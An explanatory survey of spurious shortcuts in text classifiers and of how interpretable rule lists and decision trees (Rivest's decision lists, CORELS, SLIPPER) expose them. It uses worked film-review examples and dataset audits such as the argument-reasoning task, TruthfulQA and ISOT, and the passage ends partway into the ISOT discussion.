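# Interpretable models for detecting spurious shortcuts in text classifiers, and what they cost in accuracy

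## What is a shortcut in a text classifier?

A text classifier is a model that assigns each text one of a fixed set of labels. Email services use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, websites use them to flag abusive comments, and much of the research uses them to sort film reviews into positive and negative. People supply thousands of correctly labeled texts instead of writing out the criteria, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match those labels as closely as it can.

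Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, trained a simple "bag-of-words" classifier on sentences from film reviews. Such a model counts how often each word occurs, multiplies each count by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. A word that occurs mostly in positive sentences tends to get a positive weight, whatever the reason it occurs there. The words with large positive weights included "masterpiece" and "enjoyable", but also "spielberg" and "animated". The word "seagal", from the actor Steven Seagal, had a more negative weight than "failure". Many of Steven Spielberg's films have good reviews, so his name does predict a good review in these data, but it would mislead the classifier if he made a bad film.

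A surface feature is a property of a text that a program can check without understanding the text, such as its length, its punctuation or whether it contains the word "spielberg". A shortcut is a surface feature that a classifier relies on although the feature does not determine the correct label, so relying on it fails on other data. A person can look up the weights in a bag-of-words model, but most current classifiers are neural networks, which are called black boxes because a person cannot follow their workings from input to output. Two of these networks, BERT and RoBERTa, appear throughout this literature. Both were first trained on large amounts of general text, and researchers then adapt them to a particular set of labels.

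### Why a classifier settles on surface features

Training rewards a model for matching the labels, however it does so. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrated this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with a small network that sorted pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to use location, although shape would also have worked. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but dropped to random guessing when an object's corner no longer indicated what it was.

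An ordinary test set could not have exposed the problem, because it is a random sample of the same collection as the training data and contains the same regularities. Exposing it requires a distribution shift, a difference between the texts (or pictures) a model was trained or tested on and those it is later used on. Geirhos and colleagues therefore define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions.

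This explains why a shortcut can survive, but not why a network would prefer one to a better feature that is also present. Part of the answer is that two properties of a feature matter, which Hermann and colleagues (2023) distinguish in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. Predictivity is roughly how well the feature matches the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract and use it. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that shortcut features tend to be less predictive and more available. Complexity can also keep a network from learning a good feature. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) found that transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, had difficulty learning complex but highly predictive features even from large datasets. Those features were patterns in artificial strings, so the result applies to language only by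 analogy.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, put the trade-off into a formula. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the labels in as few bits as possible. The cost of a candidate model is

L + N × D,

where L is the number of bits needed to write down the model, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per label that the model's imperfect predictions cost. A crude cue has a small L and a large D. A model that grasps the prose has a large L and a small D, and it becomes the cheaper one only when

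N > (L_prose − L_cue) / (D_cue − D_prose).

If the better model takes 10,000 more bits to describe and saves a tenth of a bit per label, the learner switches to it at 100,000 examples and relies on the cue below that. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of coloured handwritten digits, and the networks changed features in the predicted order. The theory also implies that more data does not always help, because a very large dataset can lead a learner to replace the robust solution with complicated cues about where each example came from.

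### A worked example

In an invented collection of 1,000 film reviews, half are positive. Of the 200 reviews that give a high numeric score, such as "9/10", 190 are positive.

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score in the text | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| No high score | 310 | 490 | 800 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

A rule pairs a condition on the text with the label to give when the condition holds. Here the obvious rule is "if the review contains a high score, label it positive". Its coverage, the share of all texts it applies to, is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. Its precision, the share of covered texts whose true label matches the rule's, is 190 out of 200, or 95%.

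Precision means little without the overall mix of labels. If 95% of the reviews in a collection were positive, a rule that labels every review containing the letter "e" as positive would be about 95% precise. The odds ratio accounts for this by comparing the odds of a label in texts that have the feature with the odds in texts that lack it. Among reviews with a high score, the odds of a positive label are 190 to 10, or 19. Among the rest, they are 310 to 490, or about 0.63. The odds ratio is therefore about 30, where 1 would mean no association. The odds ratio is a poor guide to how often the feature appears, so coverage has to be reported with it.

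Definitions of coverage vary. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) computes it within a label, as the share of positive reviews that contain the feature. By that definition, the same rule covers 190 of 500 positive reviews, or 38%.

### Correlation, determination and reliance

These figures all show that the score correlates with the label in this collection. They don't show whether the score determines the label or whether any particular classifier relies on it. Writers often use "spurious correlation" for all three claims, but each needs different evidence. Counting examples is enough to establish the correlation. Whether a feature determines the label depends on what the task is supposed to be, and finding out whether a trained model relies on the feature requires examining that model.

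A feature can correlate strongly with a label and still have little effect on a classifier's predictions. Ravuru and Srivastava studied MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the classifier decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Pairs with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second were much more likely to be labelled as contradictions, with an odds ratio of 10.01. Yet removing this feature from the text barely changed the predictions of BERT and RoBERTa. Three other features associated with contradiction influenced BERT but not RoBERTa. Both networks had trained on the same data, so dataset counts alone could not have predicted this difference.

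Sentiment classifiers can rely on numeric scores in film reviews. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, examined a RoBERTa classifier with 95.9% accuracy on IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews. In one very positive review, changing "7/10" to "4/10" turned the prediction negative. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, followed this up with BERT on 100 reviews that contained a rating. Deleting the rating flipped 9% of the predictions, and inverting it flipped 34% or 38%, depending on how they chose the new number. This kind of reliance is a matter of degree, since BERT usually made the same prediction without the score, but a contradictory score overrode the rest of the text in about a third of cases.

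Whether a score determines the label depends partly on how the task is defined. If the task is to find out whether the writer liked the film, the writer's own score is about the best possible evidence. Pezeshkpour and colleagues count it as an artifact because they take the task to be inferring sentiment from free text, presumably text that does not include the answer. Pang and Lee (2005) had made the same choice years earlier in *Seeing stars*, where they removed explicit ratings from reviews before asking people to compare them.

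Wang and Culotta also rely on human judgment to decide what counts as a shortcut. They call the link between a word and a label genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be a determining factor in assigning the label. For the film reviews, their annotators marked 174 words as genuine and 90 as spurious, and across the study two annotators agreed 96% of the time. Wang and Culotta then removed suspect words from the classifier step by step. Performance rose by up to 20% on sentences where a spurious word suggested the wrong label, such as a negative sentence containing "spielberg", but fell by about 20% on sentences where the word suggested the right one. The second group was larger, so the combined score went down, and anyone judging the repair by that score would have rejected it.

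### Irrelevant features and insufficient ones

A director's name is an easy case, since swapping it for another leaves the sentiment of the sentence alone. The word "not" is harder. It correlates with negative labels, and a classifier that answers "negative" whenever it occurs is plainly defective, but a reader who ignored it would be worse off still. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate the two cases with a pair of probabilities borrowed from the study of causation:

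- The probability of necessity concerns texts that have both the feature and the label. It is the chance that the label would change if one replaced the feature with something else that fits the context.
- The probability of sufficiency concerns texts that have neither. It is the chance that putting the feature in would produce the label.

In a film review, "Titanic" has low necessity and low sufficiency, while "not" has high necessity and low sufficiency. A numeric score in the invented collection behaves like "Titanic", provided the prose sets the label, because removing "9/10" from a positive review or adding it to a negative one doesn't change the label. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its sufficiency. They concede that, read strictly, this definition makes nearly every word spurious, since context can change the effect of almost any word.

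The distinction matters for judging and repairing a model. Something is wrong if changing the director's name flips the prediction, but the model may be working properly if deleting "not" flips it. Joshi and colleagues erased the trace of two features from a RoBERTa network's internal representation of sentence pairs. Erasing an irrelevant "!!" that they had planted in the data did little harm. Erasing word overlap, which is informative but insufficient, greatly reduced accuracy on the pairs where overlap misleads, which the repair was meant to help.

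### Rival definitions

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) defines spurious correlations much more broadly. It counts any correlation between a single word and the label as spurious in a language-understanding task, even that of "amazing" with praise, because a competent reader would never decide on one word alone. The paper also models how such correlations get into a dataset. Suppose a word is uninformative in the language at large, and collectors discard a fraction r of the negative examples that contain it. Among the remaining examples with the word, the share of positives is 1 / (2 − r), so discarding half gives two thirds. This share doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more data in the same way doesn't weaken the correlation. This is compatible with the prediction by Marty and colleagues that more data can reduce a network's reliance on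 a simple cue, because that reliance can fade even if the correlation stays in the data.

The term "shortcut" still has no agreed formal definition. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) identifies three in use: a shortcut is a feature that fails under distribution shift, one whose link to the label is not causal, or one that small adversarial changes can break. The paper's own definition compares two features using pairs of inputs. For film reviews, these would be pairs that differ in the score but agree in the prose, and vice versa. The score is a shortcut relative to the prose if the model separates the pairs with different scores more than the true labels warrant, and if this excess is larger than for the pairs with different prose. A classifier that used only the score would have the maximum bias of 1. The definition is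 precise but very broad. Li and colleagues prove that if a fully correct feature exists, every classifier with accuracy strictly between zero and one has some shortcut relative to it, so having a shortcut is nearly the same as making mistakes.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which covers choosing algorithms for a problem, not text classification, defines a spurious feature as one that adds information about the target beyond what the core feature supplies during training, but none after deployment. By this definition, nobody can tell from the training data alone that a feature is spurious.

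### What an interpretable model is for

An interpretable model is one that a person can follow from input to output. The most relevant examples here are the rule list, in which the first rule that applies determines the output, and the decision tree, which applies a series of tests to the input. Such a model could contain the rule "a high score means positive" for quite different reasons, depending on what the model is for.

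A rule list can replace the black box. Its rules then label the reviews, so anyone can read them to see whether the model relies on the score, and what matters is how often the whole list is right.

A rule-based model may be used to audit the data. The analyst fits rules to the correct labels, and if a rule based on scores in the reviews has 95% precision and 20% coverage, that is a reason to check how the scores got there. The rule is evidence of a correlation, but it doesn't show whether or how any other model uses that correlation.

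A rule may instead describe a black box, in which case the analyst fits it to the black box's outputs. The analyst then judges the rule by its fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the black box, whatever the true label. Suppose a neural network labels 196 of the 200 high-score reviews positive. The rule's fidelity on those reviews is 98%. That alone is weak evidence that the network relies on the scores, because a network that classified every review correctly from the prose alone would still agree with the rule on 190 of them, or 95%. The network's errors are more informative. Only 190 of the reviews are positive, so it must have mislabelled at least six of the ten negative ones.

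## How do rule lists and decision trees classify text?

A rule list works with conditions that are either true or false of a text, so the first step is to turn each text into a row of yes/no features. For a review that reads "9/10. A moving film, if a little long", the row might look like this:

| Feature | Value |
|---|---|
| Contains the word "moving" | yes |
| Contains the phrase "waste of time" | no |
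| Is longer than 100 words | no |
| Contains 8, 9 or 10 followed by "/10" | yes |

A program checks the last feature with a regular expression, a pattern that describes a string of characters. Such patterns take little compute, but they match characters rather than meaning, so this one misses "nine out of ten" and matches "9/10 of the audience walked out".

The choice of features limits what any rule can express. Cohen and Singer (1999) compared two text-classification methods that treat a word's context differently. In RIPPER, a widely used rule learner, a condition is a small set of words that must all occur in the document, in any order. The other method, sleeping-experts, uses "sparse phrases", which are nearby words in a fixed order, with gaps allowed. A RIPPER condition on "not" and "good" covers both "not good" and "good, not great", while a phrase condition can separate them. An analyst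 usually chooses the candidate features, although a language model can also propose them.

### Decision lists

Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, defined a decision list, another name for a rule list, as a sequence of pairs

(f₁, v₁), (f₂, v₂), …, (fᵣ, vᵣ).

Each f is a condition made of features, or their absence, joined by "and", and each v is a label. The list gives a text the label v of the first pair whose condition holds. The last condition is always true, so the last pair is a default rule that labels any text the earlier rules didn't match. Rivest suggests thinking of a list as a general pattern with exceptions, where the exceptions come first.

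The class k-DL contains every function that a decision list can compute with at most k features in each condition. A small k keeps each rule short, but a learner still has many conditions to choose from. With 1,000 features, about two million conditions use one or two features.

For the invented collection of 1,000 reviews, the simplest list that uses the score consists of the rule about high scores and the default "negative". It makes 320 errors: the 10 negative reviews with a high score, and the 310 positive reviews without one. Suppose a second rule gives the label "positive" to reviews that contain a praise word such as "moving" or "superb", and that it covers 250 of the remaining 800 reviews, 230 of them positive. The list is now:

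1. If the review contains a high score, label it positive.
2. Otherwise, if it contains a praise word, label it positive.
3. Otherwise, label it negative.

The first rule makes 10 errors, the second makes 20, and the default mislabels the 80 positive reviews that neither rule covers, for a total of 110.

The shortcut is now the first line of the model, and that line alone labels all 200 high-score reviews, whatever the prose says.

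### From a tree to a list

A decision tree starts with one test at its root. Each answer leads either to another test or to a leaf, which holds a label. To turn a tree into a list, one follows every path from the root to a leaf and writes the tests on that path as one condition. A tree that first tests for a high score and then, if there is none, for a praise word has three paths:

- high score: positive
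- no high score, praise word: positive
- no high score, no praise word: negative

Every review follows exactly one path, so these rules work in any order. If they stay in this order, the "no high score" and "no praise word" conditions are unnecessary, because a review reaches a rule only when the earlier ones did not apply. Removing those conditions gives the list above.

Rivest uses the same idea to prove that k-DL contains every decision tree of depth k. He writes one rule for each leaf labelled positive and makes "negative" the default. Each path has at most k tests, so no condition is longer than k. The reverse does not hold, because a list in 1-DL can have dozens of rules with one feature each, while a tree of depth one has a single test. A list is itself a lopsided tree, in which one answer to each test leads straight to a label.

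Paths can also mislead a reader by including redundant conditions. The second path above includes the absence of a score, but this tree labels every review with a praise word positive, whether or not it has a score. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) cites earlier work showing that a path can contain arbitrarily many features that a minimal explanation would omit.

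### Greedy selection

Rivest's learning algorithm builds the list from the top:

1. Look for a condition such that all the training examples it covers have the same label.
2. Add that condition and label to the list.
3. Remove the covered examples.
4. Repeat until no examples are left, or stop and report failure if no condition qualifies.

If some list in k-DL fits all the examples, it also fits those that remain after each removal, so the algorithm never has to undo a choice. The list it builds may be longer than necessary. Finding the shortest one is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

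The first step is too strict for real reviews. Ten of the 200 high-score reviews are negative, so the algorithm would pass over the score rule. Rivest left learning from mislabelled examples as an open problem. Practical greedy learners accept rules that are mostly right and still remove the examples each rule covers. *Learning Decision Lists Using Homogeneous Rules* (Segal and Etzioni, 1994) explains that this removal matters because rules overlap, so the accuracy of a list depends on how its rules interact, even if the rules are learned separately.

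A greedy learner's choice of first rule also depends on how it compares rules. Suppose that 120 of the 200 high-score reviews also contain a praise word, and that 118 of those are positive. Over the whole collection, the praise rule then covers 370 reviews, 348 of them positive, for a precision of 94%, compared with 95% for the score rule. A learner that ranks rules by precision starts with the score rule, while one that ranks them by the number of correct labels starts with the praise rule.

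Rivest also proved that k-DL is learnable from a reasonable number of examples. If a learner chooses from a finite set F of possible lists and finds one that fits all its training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error on new examples is at most ε, provided the number of examples m satisfies

m ≥ (ln |F| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With 100 features and one feature per condition, Rivest's count of the possible lists implies that about 11,000 training examples are enough for an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence. This bound assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, so it does not apply under distribution shift.

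### CORELS

A greedy learner cannot tell how far its list is from the best one. CORELS, which Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, introduced, finds the best list and proves that it is the best. It minimises

R = (share of training examples mislabelled) + λK,

where K is the number of rules, not counting the default, and λ is a penalty for each rule. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule costs as much as mislabelling 1% of the data. The list with only the score rule has R = 0.32 + 0.01 = 0.33. Adding the praise rule brings R down to 0.11 + 0.02 = 0.13.

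CORELS starts from a fixed set of candidate conditions, which another program has already collected by listing the feature combinations that occur often enough. Even a small set allows a great many lists. From 100 conditions one can build 980,201 different lists of up to three rules, and the number grows by a factor of almost 100 with each further rule. CORELS avoids checking them all by a method called branch and bound:

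1. Take an unfinished list, meaning one that could still get more rules, and give each rule the majority label of the examples it covers.
2. Count the errors that its rules make, ignoring those of the default. Divide by the number of examples and add λK. This is a lower bound on R for every list that begins with these rules.
3. If the bound is no better than the best complete list found so far, discard the unfinished list and everything that begins with it.
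4. Otherwise, compute R for the list with a default rule, record it if it is the new best, and add each unused condition in turn to make longer unfinished lists.

The bound holds because a later rule can correct the default's errors but not those of an earlier rule. For the score rule alone, the bound is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. It excludes the 310 positive reviews without a score, since further rules might label them correctly, but includes the 10 negative reviews with a high score, which no later rule can relabel. Suppose another list begins with "if the review is longer than 200 words, label it positive", and this rule covers 400 reviews, 180 of them negative. Its bound is 0.18 + 0.01 = 0.19. Once CORELS has found the list with R = 0.13, it can discard every list that begins with the length rule without evaluating them.

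Other bounds follow from the same objective. No optimal list can have more than 0.13/0.01 = 13 rules, because the penalty alone would exceed the best known value. Each rule in an optimal list must cover at least a share λ of the data, here 10 reviews, that earlier rules don't cover. Otherwise, deleting the rule would reduce the penalty by more than it increased the error. If several unfinished lists contain the same conditions in different orders, CORELS keeps only the most accurate. When examples have identical features but different labels, any list misclassifies some of them, which raises the bound further.

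When the search has no lists left to examine, the best list it has found is optimal. On datasets with hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of examples, Angelino and colleagues usually found the optimal list within seconds and proved it optimal within about 10 minutes. One of their lists used three rules about age, sex and prior offences to predict whether people would reoffend within two years, and was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that courts use. These data were tables, whereas a collection of reviews can have tens of thousands of distinct words, so an analyst has to narrow down the features before searching. For collections with too many examples, *Scalable Rule Lists Learning with Sampling* (2024) searches a random sample and bounds how far the resulting list can fall short of the optimum on the whole dataset.

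The certificate covers only the training data, the candidate conditions and the chosen penalty. An optimal list can rely on a shortcut, and probably will if the shortcut works well in the training data. The penalty also affects whether the shortcut appears in the list. On the invented reviews, the praise rule alone makes 174 errors, and adding the score rule removes 64 of them. At λ = 0.01, that reduction easily justifies the extra rule. At λ = 0.07, the praise rule alone has R = 0.244, against 0.25 for both rules, so the score would disappear from the model even though the data had not changed.

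### SLIPPER

In a rule list, one rule determines each text's label. *A Simple, Fast, and Effective Rule Learner* (Cohen and Singer, 1999) presents SLIPPER, which instead gives every rule a weight and adds up the weights of all the rules that apply. If the total is above zero, the label is positive. SLIPPER learns its rules by boosting, which trains a series of simple models, each focused on the examples that the earlier ones got wrong.

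Every training example i has an importance D(i), and at the start all examples are equally important. For a rule R, W₊ is the total importance of the positive examples it covers, and W₋ is the total importance of the negative ones. The weight of the rule is

C = ½ ln( (W₊ + 1/(2n)) / (W₋ + 1/(2n)) ),

where n is the number of training examples. The small term 1/(2n) keeps the weight finite when a rule covers no negative examples. After adding the rule, SLIPPER updates the importance of each example it covers:

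D(i) ← D(i) · exp(−yᵢC),

where yᵢ is +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one. It then rescales all the values so that they sum to one. Examples that the rule got right lose importance and those it got wrong gain it. A greedy list learner would have removed both.

In each round, SLIPPER builds one rule. It randomly splits the data, with about two thirds of the total importance in the part used to grow the rule. It adds the condition that most increases √W₊ − √W₋, one at a time, and then uses the remaining data to remove conditions from the end. This measure rewards both precision and coverage. In the first round, a flawless rule that covers 50 of the 1,000 reviews gets √0.05 = 0.22, while the score rule gets √0.19 − √0.01 = 0.34 and the praise rule gets √0.348 − √0.022 = 0.44.

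Without the random split, and with only these two features allowed, the algorithm first picks the praise rule on the invented reviews and gives it a weight of 1.37. It then divides the importance of the 348 positive reviews the rule covers by 3.9 and multiplies that of the 22 negative ones by 3.9. In the second round it picks the default rule, which applies to every review, with a weight of −0.43. In the third it picks the score rule, with a weight of 1.34. A review with a high score and no praise word then totals 1.34 − 0.43 = 0.91, so it is classified as positive, and a review with neither totals −0.43.

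Apart from the default rule, SLIPPER keeps only rules with positive weights, which makes reliance on a shortcut easy to check. Here the score rule outweighs the default, and any other rule can only raise the total, so every review with a high score is classified as positive, regardless of the rest of its text. In an additive model that allowed negative rules, those rules could cancel the score rule, so they would need to be checked too.

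SLIPPER averaged 15.9% error across 32 benchmark problems, compared with 16.7% for RIPPER with its optimisation step, and beat RIPPER on 20. *The SLIPPER Rule Learning System*, the program's own page, recommends SLIPPER for text because it can take a document's whole set of words as a single feature. Cohen and Singer consider its models easy to understand because only the rules that apply to a text affect its label.

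*Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026), however, found that reconstructing a single prediction from models of this type could take considerable effort, even though each rule was readable. It examined three other methods that add up rules, RuleFit, FIGS and SIRUS, on five datasets. Sometimes rules on the same features pushed the prediction in opposite directions. SLIPPER's positive weights prevent most of this kind of conflict. In other cases, many rules applied at once, or several thresholds on one feature overlapped, so that their contributions built up without a clear boundary. A SLIPPER model could still have overlapping thresholds, such as separate rules for reviews over 100, 150 and 200 words.

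### Reading a list line by line

A line in a rule list applies only to texts that no earlier line matched. Angelino and colleagues say that a rule "captures" an example "in the context of" the rules before it. Suppose the first line labels reviews that give a high score, and the second is "if the review contains 'boring', label it negative". The second line would not apply to "9/10, never boring for a second", because the first line would already have labelled that review. The second line's full condition is therefore "contains 'boring' and has no high score", and the full condition for line 15 requires that none of the 14 earlier lines match.

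The figures for each line depend on the order as well. Both rules in the film-review list give the label "positive", so swapping them doesn't change a single prediction. It changes the apparent size of the shortcut a great deal:

| | Score rule first | Praise rule first |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews the score rule decides | 200 (95% positive) | 80 (90% positive) |
| Reviews the praise rule decides | 250 (92% positive) | 370 (94% positive) |
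| Errors of the whole list | 110 | 110 |

An auditor who saw only the second version might conclude that the score matters for 8% of reviews, when 20% contain a score. To compare rules fairly, the auditor has to compute each rule's coverage and precision both on all the texts and on those that reach it in the list.

The default rule is often the hardest to interpret, and it can decide most of the texts. Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, found that the explicit rules learned by RIPPER covered on average only 31% of test examples. The rest got the default label, and the only explanation was that no rule applied. The study used tabular data and unordered rule sets, but the point carries over to lists. Some models send unmatched examples to a black box instead.

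Even a single prediction can be hard to explain if the explanation must be a smallest set of features that guarantees the label by itself. Finding such a set is quick for a three-line list but NP-hard for decision lists in general, as Siala and colleagues note, and they left lists out of their study for that reason. They consider claims about the interpretability of lists harder to justify than those for trees or unordered rule sets. This seems too pessimistic for short lists, where a reader can always trace which line decided a text and why the earlier ones did not, but it is fair for long lists that switch back and forth between labels.

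Correlated words cause a different problem because they can replace each other in a rule list. Suppose nearly all the reviews with scores come from one website, which also prints "rating" above each score. A learner could then build almost the same list from "rating" as from the score, and small differences in the training sample might determine which one it uses. If the analyst removes the score from the features, the learner can still use "rating". A feature's absence from a list is therefore poor evidence that the data contain no shortcut involving it.

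The same goes for whole lists. Researchers call the set of models that are almost as accurate as the best one a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If the best model has an error rate of L, and another model's error rate is at most ε higher, the two can disagree on up to

2L + ε

of the examples. The bound comes from earlier work that Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, describe. Two models disagree about a yes/no label only where one of them is wrong, and the most they can disagree is when their errors fall on entirely different examples. If the film-review list with its 11% error rate were the best available, a list with a 12% error rate could disagree with it on up to 23% of reviews. Most pairs will disagree less than this, since hard examples tend to be hard for both.

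Langlade and colleagues tested how much such models can differ in practice, using scoring systems and decision diagrams, which are closely related to rule lists. Models within one percentage point of the best training accuracy ranged from strongly favouring a protected group to strongly disfavouring it. Other researchers have enumerated near-optimal rule lists with branch and bound. This variation is worrying where shortcuts are concerned, but it is also useful, because an analyst can choose a list without the score if it is nearly as accurate as the best list. CORELS returns one optimal list and does not show whether such an alternative exists.

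### How many rules people can follow

The clearest figures for how many rules people can manage come from interviews, so they are opinions. Heider, Stegherr and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Model Requirements for Explainable AI*, held a pilot interview and four main interviews at a plastics manufacturer that planned to use a rule-based assistant on its production lines. The interviewees put the upper limit at 15 to 20 rules for process engineers, who would want to study the whole model. They thought machine operators would not care about the total as long as no more than about four rules applied in a given situation. They expected data scientists to cope with more, but considered a model with 30 to 100 rules highly complex even for them. A later summary of the case in Heider (2025), *How to Design an LCS to Create Explainable AI Models*, gives higher totals, with about 30 rules as the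 ideal and up to 100 acceptable for most purposes, but fewer than three contributing to a prediction.

*Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) reports that lists of more than about 10 rules can already be daunting, and that even finding the rules that share a condition becomes slow and error-prone. Good displays may help. In the user study of *RuleMatrix* (2018), participants used an interactive grid to explore a list of 20 rules that described a neural network, and took just under 15 minutes on average to complete 12 tasks. However, most of them were computer science students. The domain experts observed in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) explored at most one or two features at a time.

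The "otherwise" in a rule list may make it harder to apply. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) asked students to apply models from five rule-learning methods to new cases. The students were least accurate with the only ordered list, and the paper suggests that the chain of "else-if" caused this. The evidence is weak, because each student classified only two cases per model and the models also differed in size and wording.

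Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) ran a much larger study, *Rules or Weights?*, in which 340 people predicted a neural network's output using a decision tree, a set of weights or both. Weights helped more in judging wine quality, where the features contributed roughly additively, and rules helped more in classifying mushrooms, where the features did not. People's accuracy dropped when they had to recall a tree instead of looking at it, but not when they had to recall weights. This drop matters less for an auditor looking for shortcuts, who can keep the rule list on screen, than for someone who has to predict a model's behaviour from memory.

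People usually understand what a very short rule does. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), between 92% and 100% of answers correctly identified how a given condition affected a prediction about loans or online fraud. However, *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) argues that people can find a longer rule more plausible, and points out that a model which always predicts the most common label is easy to understand but seldom believable. An implausible rule is often the most useful one for detecting shortcuts. For example, a reader should be able to spot "high score: positive" in a model that is supposed to judge prose. Neither study tested whether people do spot such rules in a list of rules about text.

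## What can a transparent model show about the shortcuts in a dataset?

An analyst can search a dataset for shortcuts with a model that is deliberately too simple for the task:

1. Choose surface features that should not be enough to determine the label.
2. Fit a readable model to the correct labels, using only those features.
3. Measure its score on held-out texts and see which features it uses.
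4. Delete those features, or test the model on texts from another source, and measure the drop in the score.

A neural network's high test score is weak evidence that it understands the texts if a model that only counts words and punctuation marks scores almost as well. Suppose the network gets 90% of the labels right on a test where guessing gets 50%, and the counting model gets 88%. The network may still understand the texts, but a model with no understanding can do almost as well.

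Most published audits of this kind use weighted sums of features, such as the bag-of-words classifier of film reviews, rather than rule lists, but the same reasoning applies to both.

### The word "not"

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) is an early audit of a test of reasoning about arguments. Each item gives a claim, a reason for it and two candidate "warrants", unstated assumptions that might connect the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best run got 77% of the items right, three points below untrained people. Niven and Kao doubted this result because the task requires knowledge of the world that the data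 did not supply.

They counted how well single words in the warrants predicted the answer. Their "coverage" is the share of items in which exactly one of the two warrants contains the word, and their "productivity" is how often that warrant is correct. For the rule "choose the warrant that contains 'not'", these are simply coverage and precision, with each item counted as one text. The rule's coverage was 64% and its precision 61%. Someone who followed it and guessed on the other items would be right

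0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 57%

of the time. On the test items alone, the rule's precision was only 52%, so "not" cannot explain BERT's score by itself. Niven and Kao found a range of weaker cues, including "is", "do" and "are".

Niven and Kao then hid the claims and reasons from BERT, which left it with no argument to assess. Its best run still reached 71% accuracy. Restoring only the reasons raised this to 75%, and restoring only the claims raised it to 73%. Niven and Kao added the two gains to the 71% and concluded that spurious cues account for BERT's entire 77%. That sum is unreliable because it uses the best run in each setting. The median run did worse with the reasons restored (57%) than without them (68%).

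Their other test is much stronger. For each item, they added a copy with the claim negated, which makes the other warrant the correct one. Every word in the warrants then occurs equally often in right and wrong answers. On this mirrored data, BERT scored 50% on average and 53% at best.

### Six features and no question

TruthfulQA is a widely used test of whether language models repeat popular misconceptions. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory get 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The tree relied on tricks such as picking the odd answer out. TruthfulQA's creators responded with a new version that offers one true and one false answer to each question.

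In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) audited the new version using six features of each answer: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its length in words, its average word length, and how varied its vocabulary is. A logistic regression, which weights features as the bag-of-words classifier does, classified 68.9% of the 1,580 answers correctly without seeing the questions. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true answer higher than a randomly chosen false one, was 0.715, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

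Namjoo and colleagues removed one feature at a time. Accuracy fell to 62.5% without the count of negations. Removing the feature for an opening negation made no difference, although 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones, according to the project's web page, *judging by the cover*. An answer that opens with "No" also contains a negation, so the count already covers it. Removing features one at a time can therefore hide the importance of those that overlap. Removing the negation features together lowered the AUC to 0.592.

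Negation is hard to classify as a shortcut, as it was in film reviews. TruthfulQA asks about misconceptions, so truthful answers often begin with "No" for good reason. Even so, a score on this test can't show whether a model has learned the facts or just favours denials.

The same six features worked much better on some other benchmarks. On HaluEval QA, which tests whether models can spot made-up answers, the AUC was 0.973, because the made-up answers averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. In HaluBench, a later benchmark, 10,000 of the 14,900 test examples come from HaluEval QA, so they have the same problem. The AUC was only 0.525 on BoolQ, a test of question answering, and 0.509 on PIQA, a test of common sense. These low scores don't prove that BoolQ and PIQA are free of shortcuts, since the audit can only find shortcuts that its features express.

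### Deleting the best features

The ISOT fake news dataset contains 21,417 articles from Reuters and 23,481 from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Classifiers regularly score about 99% on it, although judging whether a report is true normally takes evidence from outside the text. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) audits the dataset under 20 conditions, using linear classifiers with one weight for each word or pair of words. It reports F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of articles labelled fake that are fake) with recall (the share of fake articles that the classifier finds) and have a maximum of 1.

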